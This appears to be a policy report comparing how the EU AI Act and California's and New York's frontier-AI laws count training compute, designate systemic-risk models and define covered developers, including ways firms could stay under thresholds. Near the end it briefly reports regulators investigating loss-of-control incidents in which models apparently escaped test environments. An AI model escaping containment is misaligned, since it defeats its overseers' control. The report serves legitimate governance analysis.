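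Some model designs legitimately lower the count. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. Erben and colleagues advise counting only the parameters used for each token. If the model with 10^12 parameters used a tenth of them for each token, training it on the same text would take about 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. The lower figure would be accurate, because the developer never performed the other operations. But an outsider who knew only the total number of parameters would overestimate the training compute tenfold.

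Low-precision arithmetic makes training faster but doesn't reduce the operation count. Halving the bits per number typically lets a chip do twice as many operations per second, and the Commission's guidelines count every operation the same at any precision. The American definitions don't distinguish between precisions either. However, a developer using the hardware method can easily make a mistake. If it trains with 8-bit numbers but enters the chip's 16-bit peak speed, it will report about half the true total.

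Whole-number arithmetic is a bigger problem in Europe, where the Act refers only to floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had advised the EU to write just "operations". Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with additions, and suggest that it could lower the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16. But they derived that figure from energy use, and the total falls much less if each addition counts as one operation.

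### A model that crosses the threshold through reinforcement learning

If a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, California and New York count the total, 1.1 × 10^26. The result is a frontier model even though neither stage alone reaches the 10^26 threshold. The developer can't restart the count by calling the refined version a new model, because the rule expressly includes modifications to a "preceding" model.

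California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made it less clear whether the model was covered. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the bill treated a fine-tuned model as newly covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million, but only if the starting model was already covered. Here the starting model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so coverage would have depended on whether a court considered reinforcement learning part of the original training.

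In the EU, pre-training alone takes the model to seven times the threshold of 10^25. Providers should estimate the total before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the Commission expects them to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life. All later development by the same provider counts as part of the same model, so releasing an early version doesn't reset the count.

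The American result is less secure than it looks from the addition, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning may go into producing attempts and relatively little into adjusting the weights. Suppose three quarters of the 4 × 10^25 went into attempts. A developer that left out the attempts would get a total of 8 × 10^25 and conclude that the law didn't apply. This is a weak reading, since the statute covers computing "for" reinforcement learning, which can't happen without attempts. But an engineer who applied C = 6ND only to the tokens used for adjusting the weights could get the lower figure without meaning to evade the law.

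Leaving out the compute used to generate training data can greatly reduce the total. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, needed about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Excluding the games would have removed more than 99 percent of the total. Erben and colleagues would count the games because the moves were useful only for training that particular program at that point. Under the Commission's guidelines, compute used to generate private training data also counts.

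Post-training compute is also no longer negligible. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20 percent of the compute budget for DeepSeek's R1. As that share grows, more cases will depend on how attempts are counted.

### A small model trained on a large model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Suppose the student's own training takes 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the American threshold. Nothing in either state's rule clearly adds the teacher's training to that total. If the student starts with fresh weights, it isn't a modified version of the teacher. This could change if the developer instead makes the small model by cutting parts out of the large one and training what remains. The large model would then be a "preceding foundation model", and its whole training run would count.

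The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. It defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The 2026 text has no such clause.

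The price of computing determines whether the old clause would have covered this student model. With chips that perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 5 × 10^24 operations take about 3.5 million chip-hours. That costs about $6.9 million at $2 an hour, which is over the limit, and about $4.9 million at $1.40 an hour, which is under it. The clause would therefore have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper.

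It also had other loopholes. The cost included only the "final training run", as reasonably assessed by whoever did the training, so a developer could have split the work into stages and counted only the last. It could also have argued that the student model was not quite as capable as the teacher model. A company would still have had to defend one of these arguments, which it does not need to do under the 2026 text.

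The Commission's guidelines take a middle course. They exclude the computation used to train the teacher but include the computation the teacher uses to write private training data for the student. A teacher with 10^12 parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to write one token, so writing 2.5 trillion tokens takes 5 × 10^24 operations. Adding this to the student's own training brings the total to 10^25, above which the presumption applies. If the developer keeps only one sample in ten, the training set contains just 250 billion of the teacher's tokens when the total reaches 10^25.

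A provider could avoid this by publishing the data, since the Commission excludes publicly accessible data, but that would give competitors the material it used to improve its model. A provider that buys outputs from another company may not know how large the teacher model is and can only guess how much computation went into generating the outputs.

Erben and colleagues would have left out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They compared it to text written by people and said an auditor may be unable to tell whether a model wrote a dataset, or which model did. But they acknowledged that recital 111 names synthetic data generation, which makes the Commission's reading easier to defend than theirs. They also explained that adding the teacher model's training compute is difficult because nobody can reliably say how much of the student's ability came from the teacher.

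Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a cruder solution. Distillation and similar techniques can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, so regulators could account for that saving when they calculate a student's total. In this example, the adjusted figure would be up to 5 × 10^25, which is well above the EU's threshold but only half of California's. Even this correction therefore wouldn't make the student a frontier model in the United States.

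In Europe, the safety duties may cover the student model by another route. The Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly, partly because distillation makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that a smaller variant remains a general-purpose model if the larger one met that test. If the same reasoning applied to models with systemic risk, a provider that distilled one of its own would owe the safety duties for the student too, regardless of the student's compute count. The provider could object that excluding the teacher's compute would then have little effect when both models were its own. The guidelines don't settle this question.

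### Checking a company's figure

The AI Office is in the best position to check a provider's compute estimate. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider's technical documentation must cover the computational resources it used, and the AI Office can request that documentation. A provider that notifies the Commission must also give its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated it. The Commission can now also use its powers to request information and evaluate models. But a provider of a free and open-source model can be exempt from keeping this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. If such a provider estimates its total at just below the threshold, it may have no documentation ready to show how it calculated that figure.

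In California, a company that concludes it is below the threshold doesn't have to tell anyone. The Attorney General could demand training records in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect the company. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. The bill's backers dropped the audit requirement in response to opposition, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*.

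The bill kept protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers, and an employee who has seen the training logs is probably the most likely source of a tip. But those protections depend on the same compute count. If the total is below the threshold, the company may not be a frontier developer, and the employee may have to rely on other laws.

Cloud companies could provide an independent check, since they already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. Software can also recognize AI training from power use and network traffic. It was 95 percent accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Neither method covers a company that trains on its own machines, and a customer can divide a job among several cloud companies. Meters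 built into the chips would cover more, but the paper cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This could expose an understated figure, but an honest developer with a more efficient training method would look the same, so regulators would still need to see the records.

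Outsiders without such access can only estimate training compute roughly. An outsider who correctly estimated 1.1 × 10^26 for the model with reinforcement learning would still have to allow for anything between 5 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^26, based on the average error in Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates.

### Staying just below the threshold

None of these studies documents a company deliberately keeping a model just below a threshold, so the concern rests on incentives. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's argument that the EU's threshold encourages providers to optimize models to fall under it without necessarily making them less dangerous. Erben and colleagues found no evidence that hiding computation in a model assembled from parts would become common.

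A developer could easily stay under the threshold by cutting training compute if its model was going to land near the threshold anyway. A planned run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could be cut by six percent to 9.9 × 10^25, probably with little loss of performance. A developer whose model was several times over the threshold would have to make a much larger cut. If David Sacks was right that the leading models have reached roughly 10^27, their developers would have to cut training compute by 90 percent to escape the American laws. The temptation is greater for second-tier companies, and for the leading companies when they train the smaller models they sell alongside their best ones.

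Developers can also move computation from training to use, where no law counts it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation each time a model runs can often replace about 99 percent of its training compute. *Beyond Training* singles this out among the known ways around the thresholds because it requires no additional training. It would be prohibitively expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but perhaps not for a company that runs a model on a few very valuable problems.

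The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no developers are stopping just short of 10^26. If many were, a chart of true compute totals would show a cluster of models right below the threshold. Public estimates are too imprecise to show this cluster, because their errors would scatter the models across both sides of the threshold.

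## High-impact capabilities, the presumption and designation

A developer that stops just short of 10^26 operations stays outside the American laws, and no official can bring its model under them. Stopping short of the EU's 10^25 threshold gives a developer less protection, because the threshold is only evidence of high-impact capabilities. The Commission can place a model in the top class by its own decision, however little computation went into it. A provider whose model is above the threshold may also argue that it doesn't belong in that class.

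The rules are in Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text on the Commission's website marks no changes in either article.

### A standard that moves

Article 3(64), in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Seoul commitments used nearly the same wording, which left room for OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1. The word "recorded" helps a little because it points to measured results. But the definition doesn't name a benchmark or specify how many models count as the most advanced.

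Under its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time its provider notifies the Commission. It expects this standard to change as capabilities increase.

How many models count as the most advanced is harder to say, but the class probably has to be much wider than the handful at the very top. Article 52 lets a model above 10^25 operations out of the class only "exceptionally". Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that developers will have released about 77 such models by the end of 2026. If only the best five counted as the most advanced, the other 72 would all have a good case for leaving, and leaving would no longer be exceptional. A provider could answer that the forecast only proves that the 10^25 threshold has become too low. That answer has some force, because the threshold is meant to identify models that meet the definition.

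Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, security or society. Read literally, this definition means that a model without high-impact capabilities cannot present systemic risk, which is a problem if the Commission wants to designate a model that is widely used but lacks those capabilities.

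### Notifying the Commission and arguing for an exception

Article 51(1)(a) covers any model with high-impact capabilities, evaluated using suitable technical methods such as benchmarks. Article 51(2) adds a rebuttable presumption that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission then doesn't have to test the model to establish its capabilities, though the provider can try to show that it lacks them.

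The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. *Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, explains that providers plan their computing in advance, so they can notify the Commission before there is a finished model to test.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider seeking an exception must submit with that notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. It can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but is harmless for some other reason.

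Under the guidelines, a provider cannot argue that its model is harmless because it has good safeguards. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. Otherwise a provider could be exempted from the duties for doing the work they require. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

The burden of producing evidence is on the provider. To contest the capabilities, it should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. One way to make a forecast is a scaling analysis, which projects a large model's performance from that of smaller ones. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability:

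- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the amount of training data and how the provider selected and processed it
- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- the tools it will use and the length of text it can work with at once

The Commission then asks whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 can rebut the presumption more easily than one with 8 × 10^25. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, contains a very similar test. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to meet that test, and the EU's General Court dismissed its challenge in July 2024, about eight months after the company filed it.

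Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the safety duties continue to apply until the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the argument. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that its information was substantially incomplete or wrong. The Commission can still designate the model later.

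These rules would have changed OpenAI's position on GPT-4.1 if the model's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI believes. OpenAI would have had to make its argument to the Commission, with evidence, and evaluate the model's risks while it waited for an answer, so it would have borne the burden of any delay. OpenAI might still not have published a system card, since the Act does not require one.

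### Two kinds of designation

Article 52 provides for designation in two situations. The first is when a provider failed to notify the Commission as required. The second is when the Commission finds that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, regardless of its training compute. The guidelines set a different starting date for the duties in each situation.

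| Way into the class | What starts it | When the duties begin | How the provider can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption, Article 51(2) | Training compute above 10^25 | When the model meets the condition | Arguments sent with the notification; EU courts if the Commission rejects them |
| Designation after a missed notification, Article 52(1) | The Commission learns of the model | When the model met the condition, before the decision | EU courts |
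| Designation for equivalent capabilities or impact, Article 52(4) | The Commission's own initiative or an alert from its scientific panel | When the Commission informs the provider | Request for reassessment after six months; EU courts |

For a decision based on equivalence, the Commission must use the criteria in Annex XIII. Three of the seven concern inputs: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computation used for training. The copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the other four: the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and other evaluations of capability, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. The evaluations can cover how autonomously a model works and which tools it can use. In a preliminary view of AI agents, the Commission has said that these two factors can be decisive.

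Under the criterion on reach, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. That is a low figure for a model sold through a large cloud service. But reaching it does not automatically put a model in the class, because it establishes only one of the seven criteria. The decision must rest on an "overall assessment" of them, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of another recital.

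The word "registered" also leaves room for narrowing. A company can download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, without registering with anyone. If a provider sells through a cloud platform, its customers may have accounts only with the platform. The provider could then claim to have few registered business users even if tens of thousands of companies depend on its model. The Commission could reply that the criterion concerns users to whom the model is available and doesn't specify who must register them. Even if it lost that argument, it could still use other evidence, rather than the presumption, to show wide reach.

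### The scientific panel

The scientific panel gives outside experts a formal way to start the designation process. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 members for two-year terms on June 1, 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may not work for or contract with an AI provider in a way that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of associated countries in the European Economic Area.

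The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the top class. An alert must identify the provider and set out the facts and reasons, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the rules, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A simple majority of the panel, 31 of its 60 members, must vote for the alert. The Commission can then request documents, evaluate the model or designate it, but an alert doesn't oblige it to designate.

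Members can begin work on an alert at any time, but the regulation gives them little help. They are paid only for tasks the AI Office requests, so they would prepare their own alerts unpaid. If they need information from a provider, a rapporteur must request it with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The Commission appoints the rapporteurs, and the AI Office can refuse the request. An alert about a little-known model may therefore have to rest on public evidence.

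### Contesting a designation

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation six months after it is made, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, so a better presentation of the old facts is not enough. A provider that thinks the original designation was wrong has to challenge it in court.

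Under the EU's founding treaties, a company has two months to ask the General Court to annul a decision addressed to it, and can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, so a designated provider would normally still have to assess its model's risks and report serious incidents. The same duties apply while the Commission considers a provider's argument for an exception.

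### The record up to December 2026

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one. No designation, qualified alert or decision on a provider's argument for an exception appears to be public either.

Notifications are confidential, and providers may well have sent some. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that the AI Office has received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since 2025. The office calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice". The page doesn't name the models or give the number of notifications.

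The missing list would let outsiders check how the Commission applies the definition. If a provider privately persuaded the Commission that its model was an exception, a rival or researcher with an up-to-date list could see that the model was absent and ask why. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the Commission accepted an exception, is still considering the provider's argument, or never received a notification. Trade secrets might justify leaving out some details, but hardly the name of a model that the public can already use.

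*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the Commission had also moved further work on the criteria for designating models down its list of priorities for the year, according to an internal document. Annex XIII can still be used without more detailed criteria, but it gives no weights and only one cut-off, 10,000 business users.

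The scientific panel has started work. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, panel members contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. At the November 23 meeting, members were still deciding the scope of the panel's first work on evaluations, cyber risk and other subjects. The Commission's account mentions no alert.

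The Commission's public statements have been about later stages of enforcement, which assume that a model already belongs to the class. After the incidents, a spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) also reports, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. By October it was investigating both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

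### Three hard cases

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, counted as the Commission wants. That is below the threshold, but the model scores level with the best in the world. It still belongs to the systemic-risk class under Article 51(1)(a), which depends on capabilities and doesn't mention computation. Article 52(1) requires the provider of any such model to notify the Commission.

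The guidelines are narrower and include only compute-based triggers for notification until the Commission adopts further benchmarks in a delegated act. For a company that trains its own model, the trigger is the 10^25 threshold. The provider could therefore choose not to notify the Commission and defend that choice by citing the Commission's own guidelines. A court might disagree, since the guidelines cannot change the Act, but the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for following them.

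In practice the Commission would have to designate the model. It could rely on public benchmark scores and, if the model was popular, on the number of business users. The provider would probably find it hard to deny capabilities that it had advertised. But the designation would not be retroactive. The Commission could not use a decision made five months after release to demand the risk assessment that the provider would otherwise have had to complete before release. It would need the more ambitious argument that Article 51(1)(a) had applied all along.

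Suppose a provider trains a new model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold, and the model is well behind the leaders, which is roughly how OpenAI described GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored about a quarter as much as o3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The provider of such a model has a good argument under the definition, because the model does not "match or exceed" the leader on that test. But GPT-4.1 came closer on software repair, and the Commission could give that kind of test more weight. It could also point to the compute total and to the word "exceptionally". The result is hard to predict, but the Commission would decide, and the duties would apply until it did.

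The position is less clear if a model led the field when its provider notified the Commission but fell behind two years later. Article 52 has no procedure for removing such a model from the class. Providers can argue against classification only when they notify, and the right to a reassessment covers only models that the Commission designated under Article 52(4). Since the guidelines reject a fixed level of capability, a company might conclude that its model automatically left the class when better ones appeared, and could then stop assessing the model's risks without telling anyone.

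There are good reasons to reject the convenient reading that a model can leave the class automatically. Under the guidelines, providers should assess systemic risks throughout a model's life. The guidelines also describe removal from the class as a Commission decision to accept the provider's arguments. A careful company would write to the Commission before it stopped complying. But the Act doesn't expressly exclude automatic exit, and the Commission could remove the doubt with a sentence in its guidelines.

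The Act is strongest when a provider fails to notify the Commission, for example after training a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and selling it in Europe. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* explains that the Commission can designate a model that it did not know about or that the provider failed to report. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so hiding the model does not delay them. The company also risks a fine under Article 101.

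To backdate the duties, though, the Commission must establish that the model met the condition at the earlier date. It can demand the training records and fine a company that ignores the request or gives misleading answers, but it first needs a reason to ask. Outside estimates can provide that reason for a model far above the threshold, but not for one at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An employee could also report the company through the whistleblower tool that the Commission has launched, according to Fortune (2026). If the Commission cannot obtain the records, it can still use Annex XIII to designate the model from then on.

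If a company's honest estimate was too low but within the 30 percent margin that the Commission allows, its duties would still have begun when the model crossed the threshold. But the Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a company that had documented a reasonable estimate would have a good defense.

### Does designation close the gaps?

The EU's lawmakers added designation to "complement" the threshold, as Mishcon de Reya's copy of the recitals puts it. For it to close the gaps that a number leaves, all of the following have to be true:

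1. Some models below the number are as capable, or have as much impact, as those above it.
2. The Commission can find these models.
3. It can show that they meet the criteria in Annex XIII.
4. It can decide before the models do serious harm.
5. Its decision can survive political pressure and a lawsuit.

Few people would dispute that such models exist. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that o4-mini was already one in the spring of 2025.

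A high-impact model below the threshold is easy to find if the company offers it to the public, because the company will publish benchmark scores and thousands of people will test the model within days. It is much harder to find if the company sells it privately to a few clients, or trains it for a specialized use and says little about it. The duty to notify begins at the threshold, so the AI Office would have to learn of these models from its own monitoring, the scientific panel or a whistleblower.

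Once the Commission knows of a model, it has the legal means to collect evidence, so doing so depends mostly on staff and time. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the AI Office can demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if the panel issues an alert, the Office can evaluate the model and request access to the source code.

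The AI Office is short of staff. Christoph describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small and notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. He cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Fortune, the Commission was adding 38 people to the office in the summer of 2026. The office has to supervise the models above the threshold, investigate incidents and answer companies' questions, so searching for unreported models below it may be its lowest priority. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that he hoped the office would not waste its limited capacity on "niche concerns".

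Delay does more damage under designation than under the presumption. A provider above the threshold has duties while the Commission deliberates, but one below it has no settled duties until the Commission finishes, so it benefits from delay. The first months of enforcement give little reason to expect the Commission to act quickly. In September, a Euronews (2026) headline read *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*. That case concerned access rather than designation, but the Commission may need access before it can designate a model. A designation should last through updates, because the guidelines treat everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. If the provider trains a successor from scratch, the Commission has to start again.

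The same default leaves room for political pressure. A model that crosses the 10^25 threshold enters the class without any official having to choose it, but to designate a model below the threshold, the Commission has to single out a company by name, which may well be American. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews that the Trump administration could treat enforcement as an attack on US commercial interests. The Commission could avoid a quarrel by doing nothing, and nobody could prove that it had given in to pressure, because the Act says only that it "may" designate. An alert from the panel would make inaction harder to defend if the public learned of it.

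Pressure can also distort which models the Commission designates. Laura Lazaro Cabrera, a director at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argued that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" or concentrate only on cyberattacks and loss of control. If the Commission designates models mainly after a scandal, its power to designate will do little to prevent the first scandal.

Designations based on reach carry the greatest legal risk. Article 51(1)(b) plainly allows the Commission to designate a model for an "impact" equivalent to that of high-impact capabilities. But the Act ties systemic risk to those capabilities, and the guidelines use that link to explain how a provider can rebut the presumption, reasoning that a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risks. The provider of a popular model with middling capabilities could make the same argument in court. The Commission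 would reply that this reading makes the words "or an impact" redundant. The Commission has the better argument, but no court has ruled on it.

A designation based on capability is easier to defend in court. EU courts usually allow the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments, and benchmark results comparing the model with the leading ones would be solid evidence. The provider could still question how close to the leading models "equivalent" has to be, since neither Annex XIII nor the guidelines give a figure.

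The Commission's power to designate models may have some effect even if it is never used. A company that plans to stop at 9.9 × 10^24 operations knows that the Commission can designate its model anyway, so it has less reason to limit computation to stay just below the threshold. Nobody has measured this effect, and it probably depends on whether companies expect the Commission to act. Christoph compares this to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first proceedings under that law within months and fined no one in the first year, yet platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw it asking questions. A first designation might have the same effect on AI companies, even if it concerned a minor model.

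On this evidence, designation works well for a strong model that a company sells openly in Europe, as long as the Commission is willing to use it, but poorly for a model that few people know about. It also cannot make up for the months that pass before the decision.

### No equivalent in California or New York

Neither California nor New York lets an official designate a model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside their definitions however capable it is. In the EU, the same model would be at nine times the compute threshold, and its provider would have to notify the Commission.

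The American laws have no exception procedure either. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier model even if it scores poorly on benchmarks. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 would therefore have a better chance in the EU than in California, provided the model was above both thresholds. Unlike the EU, the states need no expert panel or staff to judge capabilities, and foreign governments have no individual designations to lobby against. But any model the compute threshold leaves out stays uncovered until someone changes the definition.

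## Frontier developer, large frontier developer and provider

California and New York put the duties that come with a frontier model on the "frontier developer", with heavier duties for the "large frontier developer". The EU puts its duties on the "provider". A company can pay for a powerful model, own part of it or finish its training without fitting any of these terms.

### The frontier developer

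In AGORA's text of SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to meet the statute's threshold of more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains a model from start to finish meets both conditions or neither. When two companies share the work, a company can meet one condition without the other.

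The words "initiated" and "intends" make a company a frontier developer at the start of a large training run, long before it has a product. The transparency report is due only at deployment, but the act's whistleblower protections apply from the start of the run. Outsiders will find an intention hard to prove. A company could budget for 9 × 10^25 operations, keep the option of going further, and say it hasn't decided whether to continue.

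Because the definition covers a company that "has trained" a frontier model, a company remains a frontier developer even if it later builds only small models. Most duties concern only its frontier models, but the whistleblower chapter covers catastrophic risks from any of its foundation models, so employees who work on the small ones remain protected.

New York has the same two-part definition but also defines "person". The New York State Senate's text lists individuals, joint ventures and corporations, among others, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". That phrase lets the state treat several cooperating companies as one developer and add up their computation. The word "nongovernmental" excludes public bodies, so a national laboratory that trained a frontier model would have no obligations under New York's law. California's act doesn't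 define "person", so a court would have to decide whether the word can cover a loose group of companies.

### The revenue test

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The text doesn't limit this to revenue from AI or from California. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the act's most significant obligations fall on these companies. The table shows how California divides the duties.

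| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report at deployment | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk and about following its own framework |
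| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Publishing and following a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Sending the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A smaller frontier developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law, but the Attorney General cannot seek the act's penalties against it. Employees who suffer retaliation can still sue. A prosecutor might also try suing under California's general law against unlawful business practices, since the act leaves other remedies in place.

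In July 2025 the bill's author agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure that Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal for transparency rules. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, the purpose was to spare "smaller startups". By September the threshold was $500 million, one of several changes that the Assembly's later analysis attributes to opposition. The same round of changes required the shorter report from companies below the threshold. Compared with the July version, developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million lost most of their duties, while those below $100 million gained a few.

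The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But a company that has trained a model with 10^26 operations is not obviously behind the frontier, even if it sells little. The burden on such a company is also not very heavy. A training run of that size costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a developer that can afford that can also afford people to write a safety framework.

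*More on SB 53*, published in the newsletter Out of Control while the bill was still before the legislature, argues that a model isn't safer just because a small company trained it, so an exemption based on revenue makes little sense if the legislature is worried about what large models can do. The newsletter opposes the bill in general, but this objection should concern the act's supporters more than its critics. Revenue gives some indication of how many people use a company's products, and therefore of how far harm might spread. It is a much weaker indication for an open-weight model, which can reach millions of users without earning anything.

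Out of Control also objects that the test covers too much, because about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, retailers and hospital systems. This objection is weaker, because a company must be a frontier developer before it can be a large one, and hardly any of these companies have trained a model with anywhere near 10^26 operations. The newsletter makes a stronger point when it warns that large buyers could outsource training to small companies that escape the heavier duties.

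### The provider in the EU

The AI Act's definition covers that kind of outsourcing. As quoted in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, it defines a provider as a person, "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. If company A hires company B to build a model and then sells it under A's name, A is the provider.

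In California, B would be the frontier developer, because B did the training. If B is small and independent, nobody has to publish a framework, even if A sells the model to millions of people. The Attorney General could argue that A "initiated" the training by ordering it and "used" the computing power by paying for it. A liberal construction could support that argument, but the ordinary meaning of the words favors A.

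The EU has no revenue test either. A startup whose model falls in the systemic-risk class owes the same safety duties as Google. Its size does affect the maximum fine, which is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover under €500 million can therefore be fined more than 3 percent of it. This means European fines can be largest, relative to turnover, for roughly the companies that California doesn't fine at all.

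### Companies that are hard to classify

Money raised by selling shares isn't revenue, so a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no product could pay for a dozen training runs of 10^26 operations and remain in California's lower tier. It would have to publish its model's release date and supported languages, but not its assessment of whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The statute directs the Department of Technology to consider each year whether "large frontier developer" still applies to "well-resourced" developers. This laboratory is well-resourced by any ordinary standard, but the definition excludes it, so the revenue test fails to serve the purpose the legislature described.

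Fast-growing developers also take on the heavier duties late. Suppose a developer earns $300 million in 2027 and passes $500 million in July 2028. It stays in the lower tier until January 1, 2029, because only the preceding calendar year counts. Startups often advertise an annualized figure, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, but the test doesn't use it. If monthly revenue rises steadily from $5 million in January to $75 million in December, the company can advertise $900 million a year, although it took in $480 million.

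The developer could release its best model in December 2028 with only the basic report. In January it would need a framework covering that model, because the duty extends to all of its frontier models and the act gives no grace period. But it would not have to add a risk summary to the December report unless it released a substantially modified version. A company planning a January release could therefore avoid the summary by releasing the model a few weeks earlier, and would lose little by doing so.

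A large company can't avoid the revenue test by training its models in a subsidiary. The test includes the revenue of affiliates, and an affiliate is any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. The revenue of the parent and its other subsidiaries therefore counts. The duties still fall on the subsidiary, because it is the person that trained the model.

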